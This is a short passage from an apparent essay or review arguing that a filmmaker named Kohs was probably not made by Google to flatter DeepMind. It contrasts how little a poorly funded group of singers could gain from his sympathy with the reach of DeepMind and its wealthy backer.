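So the charge that Google made Kohs flatter DeepMind is probably wrong, or at least isn't needed to explain his sympathy. But the effect of sympathy depends on who receives it. The singers had little money and few people to tell their story, while DeepMind had its own YouTube channel and the backing of one of the richest companies in the world.
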